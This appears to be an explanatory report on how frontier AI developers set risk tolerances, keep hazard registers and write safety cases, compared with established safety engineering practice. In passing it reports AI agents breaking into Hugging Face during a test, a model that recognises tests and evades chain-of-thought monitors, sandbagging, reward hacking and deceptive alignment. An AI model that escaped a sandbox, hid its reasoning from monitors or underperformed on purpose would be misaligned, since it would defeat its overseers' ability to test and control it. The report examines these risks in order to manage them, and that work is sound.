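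Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) likewise presents its main claims in words. It rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". METR, an outside reviewer with access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, although it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But one person may use "low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance and another to mean 1 in 100,000, and without a stated tolerance, readers can't tell from "low" or "very unlikely" whether a company should go ahead.

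### Risk relative to competitors

Under some frameworks, a developer compares its own risk with the risk that its competitors already create. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the total risk. Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, so it could have less reason to stop if a competitor had a similar model.

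Anthropic has since replaced its clause with the argument that the risk depends on what all developers do, which it also used to justify dropping its promise to pause. Its policy no longer commits it to keep the absolute risk from its models at acceptable levels whatever others do. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, notes that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

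The argument is strongest when attackers can easily switch models. If three equally capable models are available without safeguards, removing a fourth barely hinders anyone who wants to misuse one. The argument is weaker when each company's models add a separate risk, such as a model sabotaging its developer's research.

Another invented example shows the problem with relying on comparisons. Five developers each create a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, for a total of about 5 in 1,000. Each can truthfully say that if it stopped, the other four would still create a risk of about 4 in 1,000. If all five treat this as a reason to continue, the total stays at about 5 in 1,000, even though no developer is riskier than the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let standards weaken across developers over time.

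Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. The company must still acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If it justifies continuing by comparing itself with competitors when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards. When the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest, must both approve the risk report. These rules make the company's reasoning easier to inspect, but they do not limit how much risk the company can justify this way.

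Under an appendix to the policy, comparison with competitors can also require Anthropic to do more. The appendix counts a model as "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic promises to match their overall risk reduction.

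Those promises may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Even if "imminently" covers the models Anthropic expects to build, the promises to delay still depend on what it knows about its competitors.

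None of this explains why developers haven't given a number for the risk they will accept. A company that thinks only its own contribution to the risk matters could limit that contribution to, for example, 1 in 100,000 a year. Competition is a reason to choose a different limit or make it conditional, but the company can still state the limit.

### Who should choose the limit

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, object to developers choosing the limit at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that the first risk analyses of nuclear systems established thresholds that society came to accept and that safety-critical and defence systems still have to meet. AI has no agreed thresholds. In their account, AI companies and some AI safety organisations have instead used vaguer methods and terms, and have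 used talk of an arms race to justify accepting more risk. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They want the public to decide through democratic processes how much harm to human life is acceptable, and they want AI in military systems to meet the limits that already apply to those systems.

The companies' frameworks support part of this criticism. Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost none scored above zero for seeking outside guidance. The case for applying existing limits is strongest when a company puts a model into a system that already has them, such as an aircraft or a weapon. The case is weaker for a chatbot that might teach someone to make a pathogen, because no regulator has set a limit for that. Someone would have to choose a new limit, and if a company published a proposal, the public could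 at least reject it.

### Can anyone estimate the probability?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers advanced AI an extreme danger, published a critique of the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer found that none of the frameworks stated an acceptable level of residual risk or provided for estimating probabilities. They don't insist on fixed numbers in the frameworks, but they want each one to set up a process that keeps producing risk estimates, both before and after safeguards.

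Their argument depends on the difference between finding particular risks and estimating the total risk. A developer can list every route to catastrophe it can think of, guard against each one and still face a large risk from the routes it missed. Collman and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate the chance that they will overlook a dangerous capability, fail to detect it in tests or lack an adequate safeguard when it appears. Their example is an extraordinarily persuasive AI, a danger Anthropic had left out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a company could justify leaving it out by showing that the risk is below some percentage, but not by saying that it doesn't understand the risk.

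The companies' best defence is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. Bengio and colleagues found in 2025 that there were no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of AI risk or for linking capabilities to them. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. A precise figure based on guesswork might also give a company false confidence or an easy way to justify a decision it had already made.

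Collman and colleagues argue for publishing a number despite the objection that any number would be wrong, largely because publishing it exposes it to criticism. They consider a very uncertain estimate an honest result when understanding is poor. They cite NASA, which frequently publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels that would lead it to stop. They believe disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, so they expect honest estimates to count against the companies. But a reader who expects the estimates to favor the companies has just as much reason to want them published.

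The first full estimate of the risk from American nuclear reactors appeared in 1975, and reviewers concluded three years later that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. Engineers kept the method and improved it, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, 11 years after the first estimate. AI developers can fairly ask for time, but the nuclear industry used its time to publish estimates and let others criticise them.

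Researchers have begun to do the same for AI. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if governments also required screening of synthetic DNA orders and developers safeguarded their models. These estimates combine a severity with a probability and show roughly how much the experts think safeguards would reduce the risk, but they are opinions about an event with almost no track record.

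*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, goes further for cyberattacks. Its nine models divide an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Experts judged how a given score on a test of hacking ability would affect each quantity, and a simulation combined their answers into a range. The quantities are essentially those in the worked example, with ranges in place of the invented figures. Some of the "experts" were language models standing in for people, and Murray also worked on SaferAI's review of the frameworks, which marked companies down for lacking such estimates. The results therefore show that the calculation is possible, but they are much weaker evidence that its answers are right.

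Even a rough estimate of the number of attempts can be enough to rule out some safeguards. If the developer in the worked example knew only that it faced between 2 and 200 serious attempts a year, the acceptable share getting past its safeguards would be between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000. The developer would know that safeguards that let through 1 in 20 were inadequate, but not whether 1 in 2,000 was good enough.

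The defence that nobody can estimate the risk is weak for cyberattacks, which have many past incidents to learn from, and somewhat stronger for biological weapons. It is strongest for loss of control, because there is no record of such catastrophes and no agreed account of how one would happen. A developer could still state the highest probability it would accept and admit that it cannot yet show its models stay below that limit.

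## Do developers search for hazards and keep a register of them?

A company must notice a risk before it can judge whether the risk is tolerable. Most frontier developers promise in their frameworks to monitor a short list of dangers they chose in advance. Safety engineers instead start by searching for hazards. In 2022, OpenAI staff published the results of such a search for an early coding model.

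### From a search to a register

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the order in which safety engineers work. They first define the system and the setting in which people will use it. Then they look for hazards and judge how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. They remove each hazard if they can. Otherwise they make the harm less likely or less severe, and a risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They record all this in a hazard log and repeat the work until the system goes out of use.

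Engineers search for hazards using a set method, so that the search doesn't depend on what people happen to worry about. In one common method, system-theoretic process analysis, they list every action the system can take. For each one, they ask what happens if the system fails to take it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.

Suppose a company uses an AI coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, to delete old database records. If the agent never deletes them, the disk fills up. If it deletes the wrong ones, customers lose their data. If it starts before the nightly backup has finished, the company may be unable to restore what it lost. The engineers would enter the second hazard in the register roughly as follows (the details are invented).

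| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent can delete live customer records while working on a test copy |
| Causes | The test and live databases share a password, and the agent confuses them |
| Possible harm | Thousands of customers lose orders or payments |
| Rating before controls | Critical severity, occasional |
| Controls | Separate passwords; a person approves every deletion |
| Expected rating after controls | Critical severity, improbable |
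| Check on the controls | A monthly attempt to delete a dummy live record from the test system |
| Owner | Head of database engineering |
| Status | Open until the passwords are separate; review after any change to the model or its permissions |

The review matters because a more capable model may find a password that the old one missed. The engineers would then have to rate the hazard again, even if nobody had changed the database.

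### The hazard analysis for Codex

Codex was a language model that OpenAI trained on public code and offered to programmers, including through the GitHub Copilot assistant. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe how they looked for hazards in Codex. Heidy Khlaaf, then at OpenAI, has led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants, according to her later employer, the AI Now Institute.

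The team began by testing what Codex could do. They acknowledged that this order might seem backwards, because engineers normally know a system's abilities and likely failures before they assess its risks, but nobody knew these for Codex. The model could handle two or three related variables but had difficulty with four or more, and it failed at programs in which several processes run at once.

Next, the team searched for hazards under six headings: how people would apply the model, whether it did what users intended, the design of the product, the law, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They found standard severity scales too narrow, so they wrote one that included manipulation and discrimination alongside death and injury. They rated each hazard by combining the scale's four grades of severity with five grades of likelihood, based on an American military standard.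 The rule for the worst ratings was to "stop operations and rectify immediately". For the next ratings down, senior managers had to accept or reject the risk, and for the ones after that, a management review was enough.

The paper includes three simplified examples:

| Hazard | Rating before controls | Decision rule | Rating after controls | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps people build weapons or other safety-critical systems | Catastrophic, improbable | Management review | Major, improbable | Management review |
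| Codex writes code that encodes bias | Critical, probable | Stop and fix | Critical, occasional | Senior managers decide |
| Codex adds more bugs when given code that contains bugs | Critical, probable | Stop and fix | Critical, occasional | Senior managers decide |

Before controls, two of the three hazards were thus rated at a level at which OpenAI was supposed to stop, and the controls lowered them only to a level that needed a decision by senior managers. Khlaaf and colleagues don't report that decision. They also say it is an open question how far each control lowers a rating, so the ratings after controls are closer to expectations than to measurements.

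Khlaaf and colleagues rated the weapons hazard as unlikely because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. They warned that the risk could grow as the model improved, and proposed continuous testing to monitor it. A rating based on Codex's weaknesses would therefore not be a reliable way to judge the risks of a more capable model.

Their paper is good evidence that OpenAI's staff searched for hazards in a structured way and attached decisions to the results. It is weaker evidence that they kept a register, because the sample table has no columns for an owner or a status, and the team left out the full list of hazards for lack of space.

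### What OpenAI did next

The evidence that OpenAI continued this work on later models is indirect. The AI Now Institute, which employs Khlaaf, calls Khlaaf's framework "now a de facto methodology used across AI labs", but that description doesn't show that OpenAI completed an analysis of a later model. Campos and colleagues, whose paper supplied SaferAI's criteria, cite the model card for OpenAI's GPT-4o as a foundation for structured hazard exploration, according to Stelling and colleagues.

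OpenAI also tried a different kind of search, for risks it might not yet realise it should track. In 2023 it set up a team, led by Aleksander Madry, to prepare for catastrophic risks. Madry told the US Senate that the team would have a workstream for these "unknown unknowns", and OpenAI made the same commitment in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

*Frontier risk and preparedness* describes a public contest that OpenAI ran as part of this work, asking for ideas about how people might misuse its models. The company received hundreds of entries and gave ten winners $25,000 each in credits for using its models. The winning ideas included interfering with patients' doses of medicine, disrupting flights by radio, and setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country. About 70% of entrants stressed that AI could make malicious people more persuasive, but this is weaker evidence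 than it seems because OpenAI's announcement of the contest had listed persuasion first among the risks. The winners' unusual ideas were probably more useful than this figure.

The 2025 version of the framework no longer contained the workstream, so OpenAI no longer promises to look for unknown risks, though it may still do so. The company also stopped testing specifically for persuasion, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

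The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced OpenAI's old categories with a two-part list. OpenAI tracks three areas closely: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It is studying five more, including "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI reviews both groups periodically. The framework's main table gives a capability threshold, a possible harm and the required safeguards for each tracked area, much as the Codex table paired hazards with controls. But it does not rate how likely the harm is before and after the safeguards.

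### What developers look for now

Other companies also work from short lists. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve monitor two to four areas of risk, usually drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Most don't explain why they leave an area out, but Cohere says it excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and models that copy themselves because the research on their likelihood is immature and often lacks a clear account of how the harm would occur. Anthropic left out persuasion on similar grounds, and MIRI's researchers criticised that decision because a poorly understood risk isn't necessarily a small one.

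Some companies analyze their chosen areas in more detail. Meta starts from a catastrophe, writes a scenario that could cause it, and lists the abilities a model would need. For an automated attack on a well-defended corporate network, one of those abilities is solving complex hacking exercises at a professional level. xAI divides the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Stelling and colleagues consider this the leading practice among the frameworks. Breaking a scenario into steps helps a developer decide where to put a safeguard, since an attacker who can't complete one step may have to give up.

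Even so, Meta scored only 41% for risk modelling and xAI 31%. No company published the likelihood and severity of its scenarios, and none promised to update them with what its red teams found.

A scenario of this kind starts with a chosen harm and works backwards, so it can only explain how that harm might happen. The shared password in the invented register, for example, would be unlikely to come up in a study of how terrorists might make a pathogen. Engineers also work forwards from the system and its actions.

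The companies did worst on finding unknown risks before release. Nine scored 0%, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding new kinds of risk.

Meta and Cohere did better on a separate criterion, looking for new kinds of risk after release, scoring 50% each. Cohere concentrates on security flaws. Meta describes workshops and periodic threat modelling but doesn't say how often they take place. It also promises to design new tests for the threats it discovers, but its process applies only when a model can enable a threat scenario from start to finish, so a model that helped with most of an attack might not qualify.

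### NVIDIA's repository of hazards

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also releases models, has described something close to an engineer's hazard register. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) write in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* that the company compiled a repository of potential hazards from consultations, market data and public databases of AI incidents. It mapped the hazards to assets, such as a model, so that teams can look up what might go wrong with their own products.

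NVIDIA scores each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

A hazard scores higher if it is harder to detect or predict. The frequency and the two brackets each range from 1 to 4, so their product ranges from 1 to 64. A very unlikely hazard that strikes suddenly, does permanent harm and gives no warning scores 16 (1 × 4 × 4), the same as a highly likely hazard that scores 2 in each bracket (4 × 2 × 2). The formula leaves out how many people would suffer, so a fault that permanently harms one user can score as high as one that kills thousands.

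In the template for recording hazards, a malicious prompt that leads a model to produce disinformation has an initial score of 49. Three controls (blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast people can use the system and adding a hidden watermark) lower it to 5. But no combination of the published values gives 49; the nearest possible score is 48. The row is therefore probably an example to show staff how to fill in the form, not a record of a real assessment.

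NVIDIA connects its assessments to decisions. For example, a team must repeat the assessment if it significantly modifies a component or if a hazard occurs with high severity or frequency. If a product's intended use changes from transport to defence, a business unit leader must approve the new version before release. For the highest category, which would include any frontier model, the approval must come from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee.

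However, NVIDIA, which has the most developed register, wrote in August 2025 that it wasn't developing frontier models. Simkin and colleagues consider the register suitable for a model with well-defined abilities and a known use. They doubt it would be enough for frontier models, for which they would also run stress tests based on extreme but plausible scenarios.

### The case for a short list

OpenAI says its list is short because only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm. It sets a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve. To become a tracked category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

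There is a good practical argument for keeping the list short. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so a complete list of its hazards would never end, and a team that logged thousands of small faults might neglect the few that could kill many people. A short list can also include a hazard that later proves important. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs, could undermine the company's control of every other risk. More than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

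But the five criteria only help OpenAI choose among risks that somebody has already suggested, not find new ones. Requiring risks to be measurable could also exclude a danger because nobody has invented a test for it, although OpenAI can put such a danger among the areas it is still studying. Stelling and colleagues add that neither OpenAI nor Meta, which uses similar criteria, explains why the categories it leaves out don't meet the criteria.

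The Codex analysis suggests that a company can search widely for hazards and still concentrate on severe risks. Khlaaf and colleagues searched under six headings, then used the ratings to prioritize the hazards they found. A wide search takes staff time, but the company can spend most of its effort on the hazards it ranks highest.

Setting a severity threshold before the search is also a problem because the same fault can be trivial in one place and deadly in another. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model with a badly specified goal, and ask whether the goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. An engineer would log the fault as soon as someone noticed it and raise its rating if the company gave the model more power.

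*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes problems that persist because scientists haven't agreed on a solution from those that persist because companies haven't put an agreed practice into effect. Finding all the serious hazards of a general-purpose model is the first kind of problem, while keeping a register of the known ones is much closer to the second. Feakins and colleagues think developers are in some ways well placed to start, since they already publish test results, articles on safety concerns and system cards that describe risks and safeguards. To turn that material into a register, a company would have to gather it in one place, give each hazard an owner and a status, and review the entries whenever the model or its uses changed.

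## Are developers' safety cases what safety engineers mean by the term?

On the evidence up to November 2026, developers' safety cases are mostly not what safety engineers mean by the term. Engineers start a safety case while designing a system and keep it current until they retire the system. Anthropic publishes reports on how large its models' risks are, and OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases. Both companies' work has parts an engineer would recognise, but they have put more effort into listing evidence and safeguards than into arguing that these are enough.

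### From a register to an argument

The hazard register for the invented coding agent lists controls against deleting live customer records by mistake. A safety case has to use claims, evidence and arguments to show that those controls are good enough.

Suppose the company will accept permanently losing live records at most once in 100 years. It keeps backups, and a person approves every deletion. Its engineers make three claims and collect evidence for each (the numbers are invented).

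| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete live records 4 times a year | Logs from a year's trial |
| The approver misses 1 wrong request in 50 | Testers slipped in 500 wrong requests, and the approver missed 10 |
| Restoring from backup fails 1 time in 20 | Staff practised 100 restorations, and 5 failed |

Together these give 4 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.004 losses a year, or one every 250 years, which is within the limit.

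The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims and the claims to the conclusion. A reviewer could challenge it on at least two points. If the approver knew about the test, she may have been more careful than usual, so her real error rate could be higher than 1 in 50. The multiplication is also valid only if nothing the agent does can destroy the backup. If the agent's password also opens the backup server, one mistake could destroy both copies. The estimate would then rise to as much as 4 × 1/50 = 0.08 losses a year, or about one every 12 years, with no change to the figures in the table.

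Engineers begin the safety case early because some of the best solutions are easy to adopt only at the design stage. Before building the agent, for example, the company could restrict it to moving records to an archive, where they stay for a month. After launch, engineers have to revisit the argument when the company installs a new model or when the approver's workload goes from 10 requests a day to 300. When the company switches the agent off, someone has to check that its passwords no longer work.

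Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and other industries followed. Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

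### How safety cases reached AI companies

Two papers from 2024 did the most to bring safety cases to frontier AI. In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer could make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues wrote that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. They counted design, training and fine-tuning as development.

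The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, adopted a research agenda on safety cases in the same year. Its researchers wrote sketches and templates that built on Clymer's categories. One template is for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and one sketch is for arguing that a developer's controls would hold even if the model tried to get around them. A developer would still have to fill in these outlines for a real system.

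Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their frameworks, according to Feakins and colleagues. Anthropic's 2025 promise was quite close to what safety engineers mean by the term. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's promise to develop "an affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them "to acceptable levels". Google DeepMind promised to produce a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold and have one or more of its internal councils approve it. Describing the planned response doesn't explain why it would be enough, which a safety case has to do.

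### What Anthropic's risk reports argue

Anthropic's current policy relies on risk reports, which, unlike safety cases, don't have to conclude that the system is acceptably safe. A risk report can be good even if it concludes that the risk is high.

Staff who write a risk report don't have to conclude that the system is safe. This is an advantage, because people who have to show that a system is safe may look harder for evidence in favour than for evidence against. But the developer then needs a separate rule for turning the report's conclusion into a decision, and Anthropic weakened its rule when it dropped its promise to pause.

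Anthropic's August 2026 report contains the beginnings of a safety argument. It makes two claims about misalignment, that the known faults will do little harm and that severe hidden faults are very unlikely. Together these cover much of the danger. The second claim is much harder to support, because failing to find a fault is evidence that there is none only to the extent that the company's tests would have found one.

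Besides a limit on acceptable risk, an engineer would want the developer to explain which training choices made severe misalignment unlikely in the first place. METR's finding of low risk applied only to models that Anthropic had already built. The company could still restrict or withdraw them, but it could not train them differently without starting again.

### What the safety engineers object to

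Feakins and colleagues, two safety researchers and a legal scholar at the University of York, mainly criticize the research that developers and the AI Security Institute have drawn on. Clymer and Buhl both justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification works only if AI researchers borrow the methods as well as the name. Otherwise, they suggest, developers should describe what they do as presenting evidence at deployment.

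Safety engineers' main objection is that the argument comes too late. Clymer's framework covers deployment decisions, although Clymer and colleagues say developers could adapt it to decisions about continuing to train a model. In much of the work on AI safety cases, a model counts as safe because the developer has tested it and found nothing seriously wrong. Makers of aircraft engines also test their products, for example by firing birds at the blades, but the tests are only one part of the case. The engine is safe mainly because of what engineers decided while designing it. For a frontier model, the equivalent decisions might include removing material about dangerous weapons from the training data, or rejecting a more capable design because it would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

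The break-in at Hugging Face supports this objection. It happened during a test, so a safety case limited to release to customers would not have covered the danger.

The engineers also found claims with no supporting argument. One of the AI Security Institute's templates includes the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and cites evidence for it, without an argument connecting the two. Even a very low score on hacking tests isn't enough to establish that claim. The developer also has to argue that the tests resemble the attacks people would attempt, that the testers brought out the model's full ability, and that the model didn't deliberately underperform.

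That last step is becoming harder. OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the AI blogger thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Like the approver who knew about the planted requests, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Similar test scores for the two models could therefore be weaker evidence of safety for the newer one.

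The third complaint is that researchers pay too little attention to managing risk throughout a system's life. Without that work, a safety case can turn into what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues say the AI researchers don't intend this and credit them with rigorous testing methods. But they cite another group of AI researchers, Bowen and colleagues, as an example of how the misunderstanding spreads. That group took British military standards to mean that a developer needs only one convincing safety case, after which "testing can stop". But the armed forces keep reassessing their equipment until they retire it.

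David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI shows why writing safety reports may not be enough. Robinson oversaw the reports for 12 of the company's frontier launches. After leaving, he wrote that OpenAI relied on "trial and error" and that finding problems after release "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wanted AI companies to hire people from industries that already manage high risks. This is one former employee's account, and he criticised the company's culture, not the accuracy of its reports. If he is right, OpenAI produced these reports without changing the way of working that worried him.

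### Does the engineers' own example work?

Feakins and colleagues drew part of a safety case for an imaginary frontier model to show what they want. The top claim is that the system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. The two dangers below it are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, they argue separately about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and attach evidence to each part.

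They also work through the weapons danger in steps. The model's dangerous knowledge comes from its training data, which is too large for developers to remove all of it. Developers instead use human feedback to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this is imperfect, they add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risks, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

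The example is a better record of decisions than a list of test results, because a reader can see why each control follows from a weakness in the one before. But it doesn't establish that any model is safe. Its evidence comes from published research about various models, it covers only two dangers, which can't support a claim about all catastrophes, and it doesn't quantify the risk that remains after the last step.

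Their treatment of the worst outcomes has a similar gap. If engineers multiply the probability of harm by its severity, and treat human extinction as infinitely severe, even a tiny chance of extinction is an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest using the British test that a risk be as low as reasonably practicable. But that test weighs costs against benefits, and no cost is too high to reduce an infinite risk, so someone would still have to set a limit on the probability.

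### How much confidence tests can give

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have spent their careers on the assurance of critical software, worry that AI developers define the system too narrowly, say too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack theories for predicting how a model will behave. They also point out that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that the methods used for everyday systems don't scale up to provide it.

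The missing theory matters because testing alone cannot practically show that serious failures are extremely rare. If a model gets through 3,000 independent tests without a serious failure, its developer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000 under the same conditions. To show by the same method that an aircraft system fails less than once in a billion flight hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300,000 years. They instead combine tests with knowledge of how parts fail and how a fault in one part affects the others. Developers know much less about the inside of a model, and the model may behave differently in real use than in tests, so the test results may not carry over.

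Ibrahim Habli, one of the York engineers, and other colleagues proposed a broader safety case in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the technical, social and ethical reasoning so that people can trace who decided what. A grounded case follows established safety practice, including considering the setting and matching effort to the risk.

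Under this approach, a case for an AI model that advises doctors would have to cover the hospital as well as the model, including whether doctors have time to check the advice and whether the model's mistakes fall mostly on one group of patients. The approach therefore addresses Bloomfield and Rushby's worry about narrow boundaries, but it doesn't by itself supply the missing theory of how models behave. Habli also co-wrote the York critique, so the two papers aren't independent support for the same position.

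### How good are the developers' excuses?

The simplest defence of developers is that the field is new. Feakins and colleagues accept that some safety engineering methods won't transfer to AI. They expect mathematical proofs of correct behaviour, which are already hard to apply to ordinary software, to be difficult to apply to large neural networks. Nobody can yet calculate how a change in training will affect a model's aims the way an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will affect an engine.

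This is a good reason for a safety case to contain large uncertainties, but not for it to leave out how the model was developed. A company can record what it removed from the training data, which behaviour it rewarded and what it did when a model cheated, even if it doesn't understand the finished model.

A second defence is that the AI researchers have already considered development. Buhl and colleagues included it in their definition, as the York engineers partly acknowledge. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute also discuss steps during development, and ask how far current training methods reward deception. Feakins and colleagues welcome the question but say the discussion lacks detail. They also object that Hilton's group splits the work into pieces, such as a "pretraining safety case" for the first stage of training, because this could hide how one stage affects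 the next.

The objection to separate safety cases for each stage goes too far. The York engineers themselves say that ordinary safety cases analyse single components as well as the whole system. Separate cases cause trouble only if nobody joins them together, for example by checking whether a weakness one team accepted in pretraining undermines a claim another team makes at release.

In his 2025 essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will do this work at all. A high-assurance case would justify great confidence that the risk is very low, and "timelines" here means the time until AI becomes extremely capable. He also thinks that writing safety cases could make people reason worse, and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence.

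Feakins and colleagues reply to the second point that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They see Greenblatt's complaint as another version of the old warning about paper safety. This is a fair reply about what safety cases should be, but it doesn't address his doubt about what companies will do. A developer that expects a competitor to overtake it within months has a strong reason to accept a weaker argument, even if its engineers know how to write a better one.

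### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that it believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards it for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of AI capability.

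According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI first recommends in its guidelines that developers check training tasks and penalise attempts to exploit them, because models in reinforcement learning sometimes discover that cheating earns a reward. OpenAI also wants to stop automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought, since a model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that looks harmless to monitors. It recommends that developers set thresholds that block further progress and track whether models recognise when they are being tested.

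Other measures are meant for cases where training goes wrong. OpenAI recommends using partly trained versions of its frontier models to attack the sandboxes in which training takes place. This is sensible because a sandbox that contained an earlier model may not contain a more capable one. A monitoring system should alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before the model does harm. Developers should also record what agents did and store the records where nobody can alter them.

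According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's guidelines also have the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run, and let colleagues register dissent through pre-mortems. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain how it happened. The guidelines also cover the remaining risk, the ability to return to an earlier version of the model, and investigations after an incident.

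Much of this matches what the York engineers asked for. The reviews of training tasks record decisions made during development, and the named approvers resemble the "risk owner" who accepts the remaining risk. The pre-mortems let staff argue against a plan before it becomes paper safety.

| | An engineer's safety case | Anthropic's August risk report | OpenAI's September guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
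| When the work happens | From early design to retirement | After the models exist | Before a training run continues |
| What it should establish | The system is acceptably safe for a stated use | How large the risks are | The documentation should justify continuing the run |
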